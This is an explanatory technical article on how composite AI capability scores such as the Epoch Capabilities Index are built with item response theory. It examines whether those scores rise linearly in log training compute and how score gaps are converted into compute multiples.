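# Do composite AI capability scores rise linearly in the logarithm of training compute?

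## How benchmark results become one score, and how the score is converted into compute

A composite capability score, or index, is a single number that summarizes how well an artificial intelligence model performs on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or faulty programs to repair, and a model's score on it is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Researchers use composite scores to compare models released years apart and to measure the pace of progress. Some analysts also convert the gap between two scores into training compute. For example, if a new model scores 15 points higher than an old one, they may report that the gain is equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in training compute. This conversion usually assumes that the score rises by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold, which gives a straight line when the score is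 plotted against the logarithm of compute.

### Training compute and its logarithm

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are mostly additions and multiplications. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses models trained with about 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a roughly five-thousandfold range. On a linear axis that included the largest of these models, nearly all the others would appear close to zero.

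On a logarithmic axis, equal ratios cover equal distances, so the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP is as long as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The formulas below use the natural logarithm, ln, which rises by ln 10, about 2.3, with each tenfold increase in compute.

### Why a single benchmark runs out

One benchmark is not enough to study how capability grows with compute, because each benchmark covers only a short stretch of the capability range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports that the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% of the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems for strong secondary-school students. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 87% of the competition problems at its medium reasoning setting, and 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of much harder mathematics. GSM8K therefore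 leaves almost no room for better models to score higher than GPT-4, while every model of GPT-4's generation scores roughly zero on FrontierMath, however much those models differ.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks. Saturation can also happen faster. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest FrontierMath tier in early 2026. By June, its successor Fable 5 had reached 88% on a revised version of that tier.

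A model's score on one benchmark, plotted against log compute, is flat, then steep, then flat again, and most of that shape reflects the difficulty of the test. Researchers have to combine many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of difficulty to see whether capability rises linearly with log compute.

### The scoring model

Ho and colleagues join them with a method close to item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical techniques from educational testing. IRT estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, on one scale, so that an examiner can compare students who sat different exams. In the version that Ho and colleagues use, AI models take the place of the students and whole benchmarks take the place of the questions. The expected result of a model on a benchmark is

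score = σ(α(C − D))

where

- C is the capability estimate, one number for each model;
- D is the benchmark difficulty, the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%;
- α is the benchmark slope, which sets how steeply expected scores rise around that point;
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

When C equals D, the expression inside σ is zero and the expected score is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(score/(1 − score)) = α(C − D), where the left-hand side is the logit, or the logarithm of the odds of success. Capability is therefore linear in the logit of the score, and a fixed gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor.

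An invented example shows how models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. Suppose an easy test has slope 1 and difficulty 0. Model P scores 73% on it, and since σ(1) is 0.73, P has a capability of 1. P scores 27% on a hard test, also with slope 1. Since σ(−1) is 0.27, P is one unit below the hard test's difficulty, which must be 2. Model R takes only the easy test, scores 50%, and gets a capability of 0. Model Q takes only the hard test, scores 50%, and gets a capability of 2. Q and R have no test in common, but they can be placed two units apart because P's two results link the tests. With real data, the slopes are not known in advance and the scores are noisy, so the method needs many models that have each taken several benchmarks.

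A benchmark's slope matters as much as its difficulty. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of nearly identical difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Each figure is 2.77, the difference between the logits of 80% (1.39) and 20% (−1.39), divided by the benchmark's slope. Steeper benchmarks therefore distinguish models of similar capability more precisely, but over a narrower range.

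Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They searched for the values of C, D and α that minimised the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores. For the benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predictions explained on average 71% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs, so one number per model leaves out real specialisation.

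The S-shape is also a choice. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was just as good (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). Their data support a curve that rises between two flat ends, but barely distinguish between curves of that kind.

The formula also leaves the scale undetermined. Adding 5 to every C and D leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves each product α(C − D) unchanged, so all these versions fit the data equally well. Ho and colleagues set the scale by fixing one benchmark, the language test WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65.

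### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a running version of this method, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it has described as a combination of 41 benchmarks. The ECI uses the formula above, but the fitting is now Bayesian, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity along with a best estimate. Epoch AI reports the average of the range as a model's ECI, together with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. OpenAI's o1, for instance, has an ECI of 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7.

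After the fit, Epoch AI shifts and scales the raw values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One ECI point is therefore defined only as a twentieth of the estimated distance between these two models. Their scores are fixed by definition and so have no uncertainty, and the interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them.

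Other scales use different conventions. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the ECI to a benchmark of computer-science research, sets a model named Kimi K2.7 at zero and counts ten points per logit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ties its scale to an external measure, the time skilled people need for the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the ECI can include many benchmarks because it has no such tie, but that this also makes it harder to interpret.

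The ECI is calculated from one score for each model on each benchmark, whereas standard IRT uses pass or fail results on each question. For MMLU, a general-knowledge test of about 16,000 questions, the calculation uses only the average accuracy, and for some benchmarks the input is already an average of averages. Ho and colleagues chose this method because question-level results are not public for many benchmarks, but they note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, the ECI uses a model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort.

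An outside check suggests that the coarse data do little harm to the ranking. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simple IRT model to task-level results from a different collection of benchmarks and compared the resulting scores with the ECI for 74 models. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. But rank correlation measures only order, and converting scores into compute depends on the distances between models, which can differ even when two scales rank the models the same way.

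### How this differs from an average of percentages

The ECI behaves differently from a plain average of percentages. If one model improves from 1% to 7% on one test and another improves from 47% to 53% on a different test, each gain raises an average by the same amount. In logits, the first gain is about 2.0 and the second about 0.24, so under the scoring formula the first model has gained about eight times as much capability if the benchmarks have the same slope. An average of percentages also cannot exceed 100, so it has to flatten as models approach that limit, regardless of their actual capability. The ECI has no maximum, but benchmark scores near 0% and 100% carry little information, and the fit has to treat them with care.

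Composite scores also differ because tests are missing or change. An average is fair only if every model took the same tests, and changing the list changes the scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, bases its Intelligence Index on a short list of current evaluations. In June 2026, when the list had ten evaluations, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. In July, when the list had nine, the same model scored 60, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The drop presumably came from the change in the index, since the model was the same. The July article also put Claude Opus 5 one point ahead of Fable 5 on that index, while Fable 5 led on the ECI by 161 to 159.

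The ECI can handle a changing list of benchmarks because it estimates the difficulty of each one. But Epoch AI refits all the data together every time, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. For example, o1 scored about 141 in Epoch AI's early figures and 142.7 in later ones. Applying a conversion rule measured on one edition of the index to scores from another adds this drift to the result.

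### From a score to a compute multiple

To link the score with compute, Ho and colleagues write

C = k ln F + b

Here F is a model's training compute in FLOP. The compute slope k is the rise in the capability estimate per unit of natural-log compute, so a tenfold increase in compute raises C by 2.3k. The remaining term, b, sets the height of the line. Better algorithms or better data raise b, because a model then reaches the same capability with less compute. Solved for compute, the equation becomes

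F = exp((C − b)/k)

Now take two models that share the same k and the same b, and divide the compute of the second by the compute of the first. The terms in b cancel, and the ratio is

F₂/F₁ = exp(ΔC/k)

where ΔC is the difference between the two capability estimates. This is the whole conversion. It makes no difference where the zero of the scale lies, because ΔC is a difference. The size of the unit drops out as well, since doubling every score doubles both ΔC and k. The arbitrary anchors of the ECI therefore do no harm here, provided that k and ΔC come from the same scale.

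Suppose, for example, that a reference family, a group of models of several sizes trained with the same algorithms and data, gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Then k is 10/2.3, or about 4.3. Suppose also that the family's model at 10²⁵ FLOP scores 130 and a new model from another developer scores 145. The 15-point difference corresponds to a compute ratio of exp(15/4.3), which is about 10¹·⁵, or 32. The reference family would therefore need about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach 145. That amount is the new model's compute equivalent.

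Suppose the new model actually took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. With the reference method, that much compute would have produced a score of 140. The other five points came from better algorithms and data, and are equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 to the power 0.5, or about 3.2. Analysts say the model's effective compute is 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the compute used multiplied by the efficiency gained relative to the reference method. In the notation above, b has risen by 5. Ho and colleagues estimate yearly algorithmic progress in the same way, as exp(Δb/k), where Δb is the rise in b over a year among the leading models.

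A small error in k can cause a large error in the compute estimate, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. If the reference family actually gained 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 15 points would convert to a factor of 75. The formula also gives a finite answer for every gain, even one the reference method could never reach with any amount of compute.

### The line comes after the index

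The equation for compute is separate from the scoring model, σ(α(C − D)), which includes neither F nor a release date. Epoch AI states that it uses only benchmark results and makes no assumption about how capability relates to compute. Once the capability estimates are complete, Ho and colleagues bring in the compute figures and estimate k from model families trained at several sizes. They grant in a footnote that the relation between C and ln F might not be linear.

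*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes a statistical model that includes the logarithm of a language model's parameter count in the capability estimate, along with a residual term for everything else. A straight-line relation between capability and log parameter count is then partly an assumption of the fit. The ECI does not assume a straight line, so the data can contradict one.

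Compute data influenced the scoring method more than the formulas suggest, through the choice of an S-curve. Ho and colleagues chose this curve partly because earlier work by David Owen found that benchmark scores followed a roughly S-shaped path as compute grew. If the score on a benchmark is a logistic function of ln F, its logit is linear in ln F, and the scoring formula then makes C linear in ln F too. A linear relationship between the ECI and log compute therefore partly restates what Owen found on single benchmarks.

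## Four different claims that a score is linear in log compute

An analyst who says that a composite score rises linearly with log compute may mean any of four things. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

- The family claim: within one model family, the score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute.
- The scatter claim: on a plot of score against log compute that includes models from every developer and year, the points lie around a straight line.
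- The time claim: the best available score rises by the same amount each year.
- The definition claim: the score is linear in the logarithm of effective compute because the analyst has defined effective compute, or the score, to make it so.

The family claim is the narrowest. It corresponds to C = k ln F + b with a single value of b. Ho and colleagues rely on it to estimate k, which averages 0.168 over three families of Meta's Llama models. Under the other three claims, the methods can change as compute grows.

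### Across all models

Each Llama family has only four models, which is very little data for estimating a slope. Ho and colleagues therefore also fitted one line through every model that had a compute estimate. This gave k = 0.22, about a third higher than the family average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.24. The interval excludes the family average, but it reflects only how widely the points spread around the line, not the bias that Ho and colleagues describe. Models trained with more compute usually came later and used better algorithms and data, so the slope of a line through all models includes the effects of those improvements as well as the effect of compute.

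In an invented example, every model family gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, better methods add 3 points a year to every new model, and the largest training run grows tenfold every two years. Over two years, the leading model gains 10 points from compute and 6 from methods. A line through the leading models therefore rises 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, although each family gains only 10. If developers also release small models every year, release date and compute are less closely correlated, and a line fitted to all the models has a slope between 10 and 16.

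One remedy is to add the release date to the regression, so that the capability estimate rises by a fixed amount each year at constant compute. Ho and colleagues did this and estimated a gain of 0.37 capability units a year (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46). They converted this into a twentyfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, with an interval from 7 to 40. They do not report the k from this regression, but the two figures imply a value of about 0.12 (0.37 divided by ln 20).

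That is roughly half the slope of the plain scatter, which uses much the same data. The regression with dates is not clearly better, because compute and release date rise together, and many ways of attributing the score gains to one or the other fit almost equally well. Ho and colleagues give this as the method's main problem, and they use the regression only as a check on their family-based estimate.

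The choice greatly affects how a score gap converts into compute. With the scatter's k of 0.22, the gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 converts to a factor of about 120. The family average of 0.168 gives about 520, and the k implied by the regression with dates gives several thousand.

The scatter plot has other faults, some of which flatten the line. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI replied that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that its coverage of small models is patchier because it prioritises testing frontier models. The left end of the plot sits too high if the small models tested are mostly unusually good ones, and the right end sits too low if the newest closed models are missing.

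The training compute on the horizontal axis also covers different things for different models. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, once made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also spend compute on generating synthetic data, training models to reason, and distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. A distilled model can score far above others with the same recorded compute, because that figure excludes the larger model's training run.

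A single pair of models can give a very misleading estimate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and, by the estimate of Ho and colleagues, about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, take the separation of compute from methods a step further. They use 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Their measure of capability is the score on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, after a correction for random guessing. They assume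 that

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

where y is the corrected score and c is training compute. The term δ is a fixed bonus for the period in which a model appeared, ν is a fixed bonus for its developer, and ε is whatever remains. The straight line in log compute is therefore an assumption of the regression. The left-hand side is the logit of the score, which under the ECI's scoring formula is itself linear in capability, so this is the scatter claim with corrections for date and developer.

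The fitted β is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in performance, and 47% is not explained by compute, date or developer. Mertens and colleagues find that even among one developer's models, after allowing for compute and date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. A compute estimate read off the fitted line for a single model is therefore likely to be wrong by a factor of that order.

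The regression also gives some evidence that the line bends. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median training compute and fitted each half separately. β was 1.10 below the median and 0.47 above it. A tenfold increase in compute thus gave less than half the gain among the larger models, as it would on a concave curve.

The bend may be real, but these data cannot establish it. Each half has only 61 models, and the compute figures for some of the largest closed models are guesses by outsiders, which Mertens and colleagues describe as subject to substantial uncertainty. Random errors in compute flatten a fitted line, and so does overestimating the largest runs. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about eight times the largest run in the data of Ho and colleagues.

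### Over time at the frontier

The time claim has the cleanest data, since release dates are public. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the models that held the highest ECI on the day of their release, using the index as of 1 September 2026. The record has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, based on thirteen record-setting models. The non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 gained 6 points a year, based on ten. In September 2024, the reasoning line was already about five points above the non-reasoning line.

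Neither fit includes compute. The lines could show the effect of compute only if compute had grown and methods had improved at steady rates, and there is direct evidence against this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and suggests better data as the most likely reason.

A score can rise linearly over time even when its relationship with log compute is strongly curved. In the invented figures below, the leading developer multiplies its training compute by ten each year. Each tenfold increase adds less to the score than the last, but better algorithms and data happen to make up the difference.

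| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Points gained from compute | Points gained from better methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | – | – | 120 |
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 12 | 2 | 134 |
| 2 | 10²⁶ | 8 | 6 | 148 |
| 3 | 10²⁷ | 4 | 10 | 162 |

The score rises by exactly 14 points a year. Because compute grows tenfold each year, a plot of the same four models against log compute is also a straight line, rising 14 points per tenfold increase, so the scatter claim appears to hold too. Only the family claim fails, because a family trained with the year 0 methods would gain 12 points, then 8, then 4.

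The straight line gives the wrong factor when used to convert score gains into compute, even for the year 1 model, which scores 14 points above the year 0 model. The year 0 methods would need about 18 times the compute to match it, because they reach only 132 at 10²⁵ FLOP and need another quarter of an order of magnitude to reach 134. The straight line gives a factor of ten. For the year 3 model, which scores 162, it gives a factor of 1,000, but the year 0 methods reach only 144 with that much compute. If their gains keep shrinking at the same rate, the next tenfold increase adds nothing, and no amount of compute would take them to 162.

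Such an exact coincidence is unlikely, but the example needs only a rough balance between the two sources of progress. Developers who see weaker returns from compute have a reason to put more effort into data and algorithms, which would push the two sources towards that balance.

### By definition

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI systems will automate their own development, makes the straight line part of its forecasting model. The version of August 2026 sets the ECI to be an affine function of log effective compute, meaning a constant plus a multiple:

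ECI = A + B log₁₀ E

where E is effective compute. Two conditions fix A and B. The present level of effective compute must correspond to the present top ECI, which the model takes as 161, and the present growth rate of effective compute must correspond to the present growth of the ECI, taken as 15 points a year. The forecasters spell out what follows: each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points, and improvements in software add points at a rate that is currently constant.

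The constant B is therefore the ratio of two growth rates and does not come from any model family. If effective compute grows by a factor of about 30 a year, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, B is 10 points per tenfold increase. If it grows a hundredfold a year, B is 7.5. The forecasters have to estimate the growth of effective compute, and any error in that estimate causes an error in B.

Whether evidence could count against such a definition depends on how the analyst measures effective compute. Effective compute includes an efficiency gain, which compares methods at equal capability, so the analyst needs a measure of capability to calculate that gain, as the AI Futures Project also acknowledges.

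Suppose the measure is the ECI itself. A new model's effective compute is then the amount of compute the reference family would need to reach the same ECI. Plotting the new model's ECI against its effective compute always puts it on the reference family's curve, whether that curve is straight or flattening, because the compute figure comes from that curve. New models therefore can't confirm or refute a linear relationship. Only the reference family's own results can, and they test the family claim.

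Many analysts skip the lookup and calculate effective compute from the formula exp(ΔC/k). This makes the line straight regardless of the reference family's results, so even those results can't be used to test it.

The software term protects a forecasting model in a similar way. Suppose that B is 10, that training compute triples in a year, and that the top ECI rises by 8 points instead of the expected 15. The forecaster concludes that effective compute grew by a factor of 10⁰·⁸, or 6.3, and so that software contributed a factor of 2.1. This keeps the straight line and changes only the estimate of software progress. The published estimates of that progress that Epoch AI collected for pre-training run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, which leaves plenty of room for such corrections. Only an extreme result would be hard to explain this way. If the score had risen by 3 points, software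 would have had to get worse over the year, which hardly anyone would believe.

A definition of this kind can still be wrong if effective compute comes from a different measure of capability. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, over the period they studied, progress shared by all developers multiplied effective compute by 7.5 on MMLU-Pro but by 11 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. So a model can have two values of effective compute, and the ECI cannot be exactly linear in the logarithm of both unless one is always a constant multiple of a fixed power of the other.

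METR's time horizons allow another check of this kind. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a given success rate. Forecasters disagree about whether log time horizon bends upwards when plotted against log effective compute. If the ECI is linear in log effective compute by definition, any such bend must also appear when log time horizon is plotted against the ECI. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between log time horizon and their own capability estimate, with an R² of 0.85. That rules out a sharp bend among models up to 2025, though the remaining scatter could easily obscure a mild one.

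Effective compute also has to be a single number for each model, which requires the old and new methods to produce parallel lines. If a better method makes the line steeper, the efficiency gain depends on how much compute the developer uses. Ho and colleagues estimated how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year, and their estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, depending on the level. Each estimate is based on 6 to 12 models, and they call the method quite unreliable, so the results don't establish whether the lines are parallel. The AI Futures Project itself calls the idea that training compute is one number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

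### The claim that a conversion needs

A conversion into compute needs the family claim, because b drops out of the formula only when the algorithms and data stay the same.

The scatter and time claims cannot replace the family claim, since both can be true while every family's curve bends. The family claim can also be true when they are false. The jump from 6 to 14 points a year is not evidence against the family claim, because a new training method can raise b faster while each family still gains a fixed amount per tenfold increase in compute. The definition claim either assumes the family claim or has no bearing on how much compute a real family would need.

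The family claim also has to hold over the range of scores being converted. The largest model in the Llama families that Ho and colleagues used, Llama 3.1-405B, has an ECI of 129, while Claude Fable 5, which held the record in Epoch AI's data in June 2026, has 162. Converting Fable 5's score into Llama-equivalent compute therefore requires assuming that the Llama line stays straight for 33 points beyond its last measured model.

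## Why a straight line could be expected

Two assumptions about how models from a single family perform on individual benchmarks would support the family claim. One is that each score follows an S-curve as compute grows, and the other is that the share of wrong answers falls as a power of compute.

### If every benchmark follows an S-curve

Suppose that a family's expected score on one benchmark is

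score = σ(β ln F + h)

where β sets how steeply the score climbs with compute and h sets where on the compute axis the climb happens. Every benchmark has its own β and h. The index assumes that the same score equals σ(α(C − D)). Since σ never takes the same value twice, the two expressions agree only if α(C − D) = β ln F + h. They agree on every benchmark at once when

C = k ln F + b, α = β/k, D = b − kh/β

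Putting these values into α(C − D) gives (β/k)(k ln F + kh/β) = β ln F + h. The constants k and b are the same for all benchmarks, and the analyst can choose them freely because the scale has no natural unit or zero. The difficulty D is the capability that the family reaches at the compute where it scores 50%.

The line is exact however much the benchmarks differ in steepness and difficulty, but each benchmark's curve must be logistic in ln F, which is a stricter condition than being S-shaped.

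Early evidence for S-curves came from David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to Ho and colleagues, Owen found that benchmark performance was moderately predictable from training compute. Forecasts were hardest before a benchmark reached the steep part of its curve. Owen also considered a straight line cut off at the bottom and top, which is not straight in logits. If a score climbs from 10% to 90% in four equal steps of 20 points, its logit rises by 1.35, 0.85, 0.85 and 1.35. C could therefore bend considerably even if benchmark scores roughly fit a sigmoid.

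### The shared-bend test

The argument also works in reverse. Under the scoring formula, the logit of every benchmark is α(C − D), which is C shifted by D and scaled by α. If C bends at some level of compute, every benchmark's logit must bend there too, in the same proportion.

Suppose a family gains 10 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute up to 10²⁵ FLOP, and 6 points after that. On WeirdML, which has a benchmark slope of 0.08, the logit gain per tenfold increase would drop from 0.80 to 0.48. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it would drop from 2.10 to 1.26. Both gains would fall by 40% at 10²⁵ FLOP.

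The test is to plot the logits of several benchmarks against ln F for one family. If all the plots are straight, C is linear in log compute. If they all bend together, C bends. If they bend at different levels of compute, no single C reproduces the scores exactly, and the shape of the fitted C depends on which benchmarks the index includes. A related check, which needs no compute figures, is to plot one benchmark's logit against another's. When one C underlies both benchmarks, this plot is straight whether or not C bends.

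The test works only when scores are well away from 0% and 100%. On a 100-question benchmark, one lucky answer that raises the score from 98% to 99% increases the logit by 0.70, which can look like a bend in the line.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, come close to running this test. They used small language models that other researchers had trained on 25 mixtures of data, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used item response theory to estimate the models' ability separately on each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then plotted it against log compute. They found a linear relationship on all ten, which they show for one representative mixture, and they report that the other mixtures look the same.

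This directly supports the straight line, but only among models far smaller than Llama 3.1-405B. Truong and colleagues also compared their line with a curved alternative only by how well each ranked the data mixtures, which is a weak test for curvature.

The reported correlations between the abilities estimated from most pairs of benchmarks are high, including 0.99 between an easier and a harder set of science questions. But a high correlation is only weak evidence that two curves have the same shape. For example, a curve whose successive gains shrink from 1.10 to 0.85, 0.76 and 0.72 has a correlation of 0.996 with a straight line.

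Their analysis also works question by question, while the ECI uses the average score on each benchmark, and an average of S-curves is generally not an S-curve of the same kind. For example, if half of a benchmark's questions have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty +3, all with slope 1, the logit of the average score rises by only 0.20 when ability rises from 0 to 1, because models at that level solve nearly all the easy questions and few of the hard ones. It rises by 0.96 when ability rises from 5 to 6. The logit of this benchmark's score therefore bends upwards against log compute even if ability is linear in log compute. Other benchmarks may bend at different ability levels, depending on their mix of questions.

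### If the error rate follows a power law

Let E be the share of questions that a model gets wrong, and suppose that

E = aF^(−γ)

Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the error rate by the same factor, 10^(−γ). The accuracy is 1 − E, and its logit is

ln((1 − E)/E) = γ ln F − ln a + ln(1 − E)

The expression γ ln F − ln a is a straight line in ln F. The remaining term, ln(1 − E), is negative and approaches zero as the model nears a perfect score, so the logit gets closer to that line.

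If γ = 0.3, a tenfold increase in compute roughly halves the error rate. For a model that starts by getting half the questions wrong, three tenfold increases bring the error rate to 25%, 12.6% and 6.3%. The logit of its accuracy rises from 0 to 1.10, 1.94 and 2.70, with gains of 1.10, 0.85 and 0.76. Later gains approach 0.69, which is 0.3 × ln 10.

The logit rises by γ/(1 − E) per unit of ln F, where γ is the exponent and 1 − E is the accuracy. This slope approaches γ as accuracy nears 100%. It is 1.1 times γ at 90% accuracy, twice γ at 50%, and ten times γ at 10%. The power law cannot hold at low enough compute, because it would give an error rate above 100%.

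The curvature depends on a model's accuracy on the benchmark, so it appears at low compute on an easy benchmark and at high compute on a hard one. The bends all curve in the same direction, so they do not cancel out when an index joins the benchmarks. In the invented example below, two benchmarks follow the power law with γ = 0.3. The family scores 50% on the easy one at compute F₀ and 50% on the hard one at 100 F₀. The index drops each benchmark once the family scores about 94% on it. The easy one has a benchmark slope of 1.

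| Increase in compute | Logit gain, easy benchmark | Logit gain, hard benchmark | Gain in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₀ to 10 F₀ | 1.10 | – | 1.10 |
| 10 F₀ to 100 F₀ | 0.85 | – | 0.85 |
| 100 F₀ to 1,000 F₀ | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 F₀ to 10,000 F₀ | – | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 F₀ to 100,000 F₀ | – | 0.76 | 0.53 |

In the third step, the hard benchmark's logit rises by 1.10 while C rises by 0.76, so the fit gives that benchmark a slope of 1.44, and every later gain on it counts for less in C. Adding a still harder benchmark would repeat the process. C keeps flattening although each benchmark's logit approaches a straight line. The flattening comes from fitting logistic curves to scores that follow a different curve, and another response curve would remove it.

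The published fit closest to this assumption comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on twelve benchmarks. After correcting for random guessing, they fitted

−ln p = aF^(−γ)

where p is the accuracy. For accurate models, −ln p is almost equal to the error rate, so this is nearly the same power law. At low accuracy, it keeps p above zero and produces an S-curve. Its logit is also concave in ln F, but less so. The rise per unit of ln F is 2.6 times its final value at 10% accuracy, 1.4 times at 50% and 1.05 times at 90%.

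Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K word problems. The formula thus works well over a modest extrapolation, but these results do not show whether C bends. None of the rival formulas they tested was a plain logistic curve in log compute, and their largest models were trained with about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than the smallest models in Ho and colleagues' compute data.

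In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, β was less than half as large among the larger models. This is compatible with a power law in the error rate, which would make β fall by that much between models at about 35% accuracy and models at about 80%.

### From next-word prediction to benchmark accuracy

Researchers have much firmer evidence of power laws for the loss on next-word prediction. This loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

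L = L∞ + aF^(−γ)

where L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), such laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers predict the loss of an expensive model from cheap ones.

This power law holds only under certain conditions. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, with 280 billion, using the same training compute and four times as much data. Models in the same family may therefore not lie on one curve if their ratios of data to parameters differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the power law as a local empirical model, because the exponent can differ between experimental regimes.

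Researchers usually convert loss to accuracy by fitting another S-curve. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) explains that a weak model has a high loss and guesses at random, while a strong one has a low loss and an accuracy that levels off at 100%. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same kind of fit, following Meta's method for Llama 3. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) instead models the average error over many benchmarks as an exponential function of the loss.

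If accuracy is a logistic function of loss, its logit is u − vL for some constants u and v. Inserting the power law gives

logit = u − vL∞ − vaF^(−γ)

This curve is concave in ln F. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10^(−γ) times as much to the logit as the one before, and the logit never exceeds u − vL∞. The best-supported law about training compute, combined with the usual link to accuracy, therefore predicts diminishing gains.

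The bend is more visible when the exponent γ is larger. With γ = 0.05, the logit would rise 65% as fast per unit of ln F at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as at 10²³ FLOP, so a straight line would be a fair approximation over the range that Ho and colleagues study. With γ = 0.3, it would rise only 8% as fast. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the exponent is small in many language-model experiments, which favours the straighter curve. But the estimate of γ rises with the estimate of the floor, L∞, because a higher floor leaves a smaller excess loss, which must shrink proportionally faster to fit the same data.

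The shared-bend test applies here too. If a single general loss determined all benchmark scores, C would be a linear function of that loss, and the benchmarks would all bend together. If each benchmark depends on its own loss, with its own exponent and floor, the bends can differ.

Power laws are less well established for benchmark error than for loss, partly because a benchmark may contain material quite different from the training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that the original laws describe prediction on text from the same distribution as the training data.

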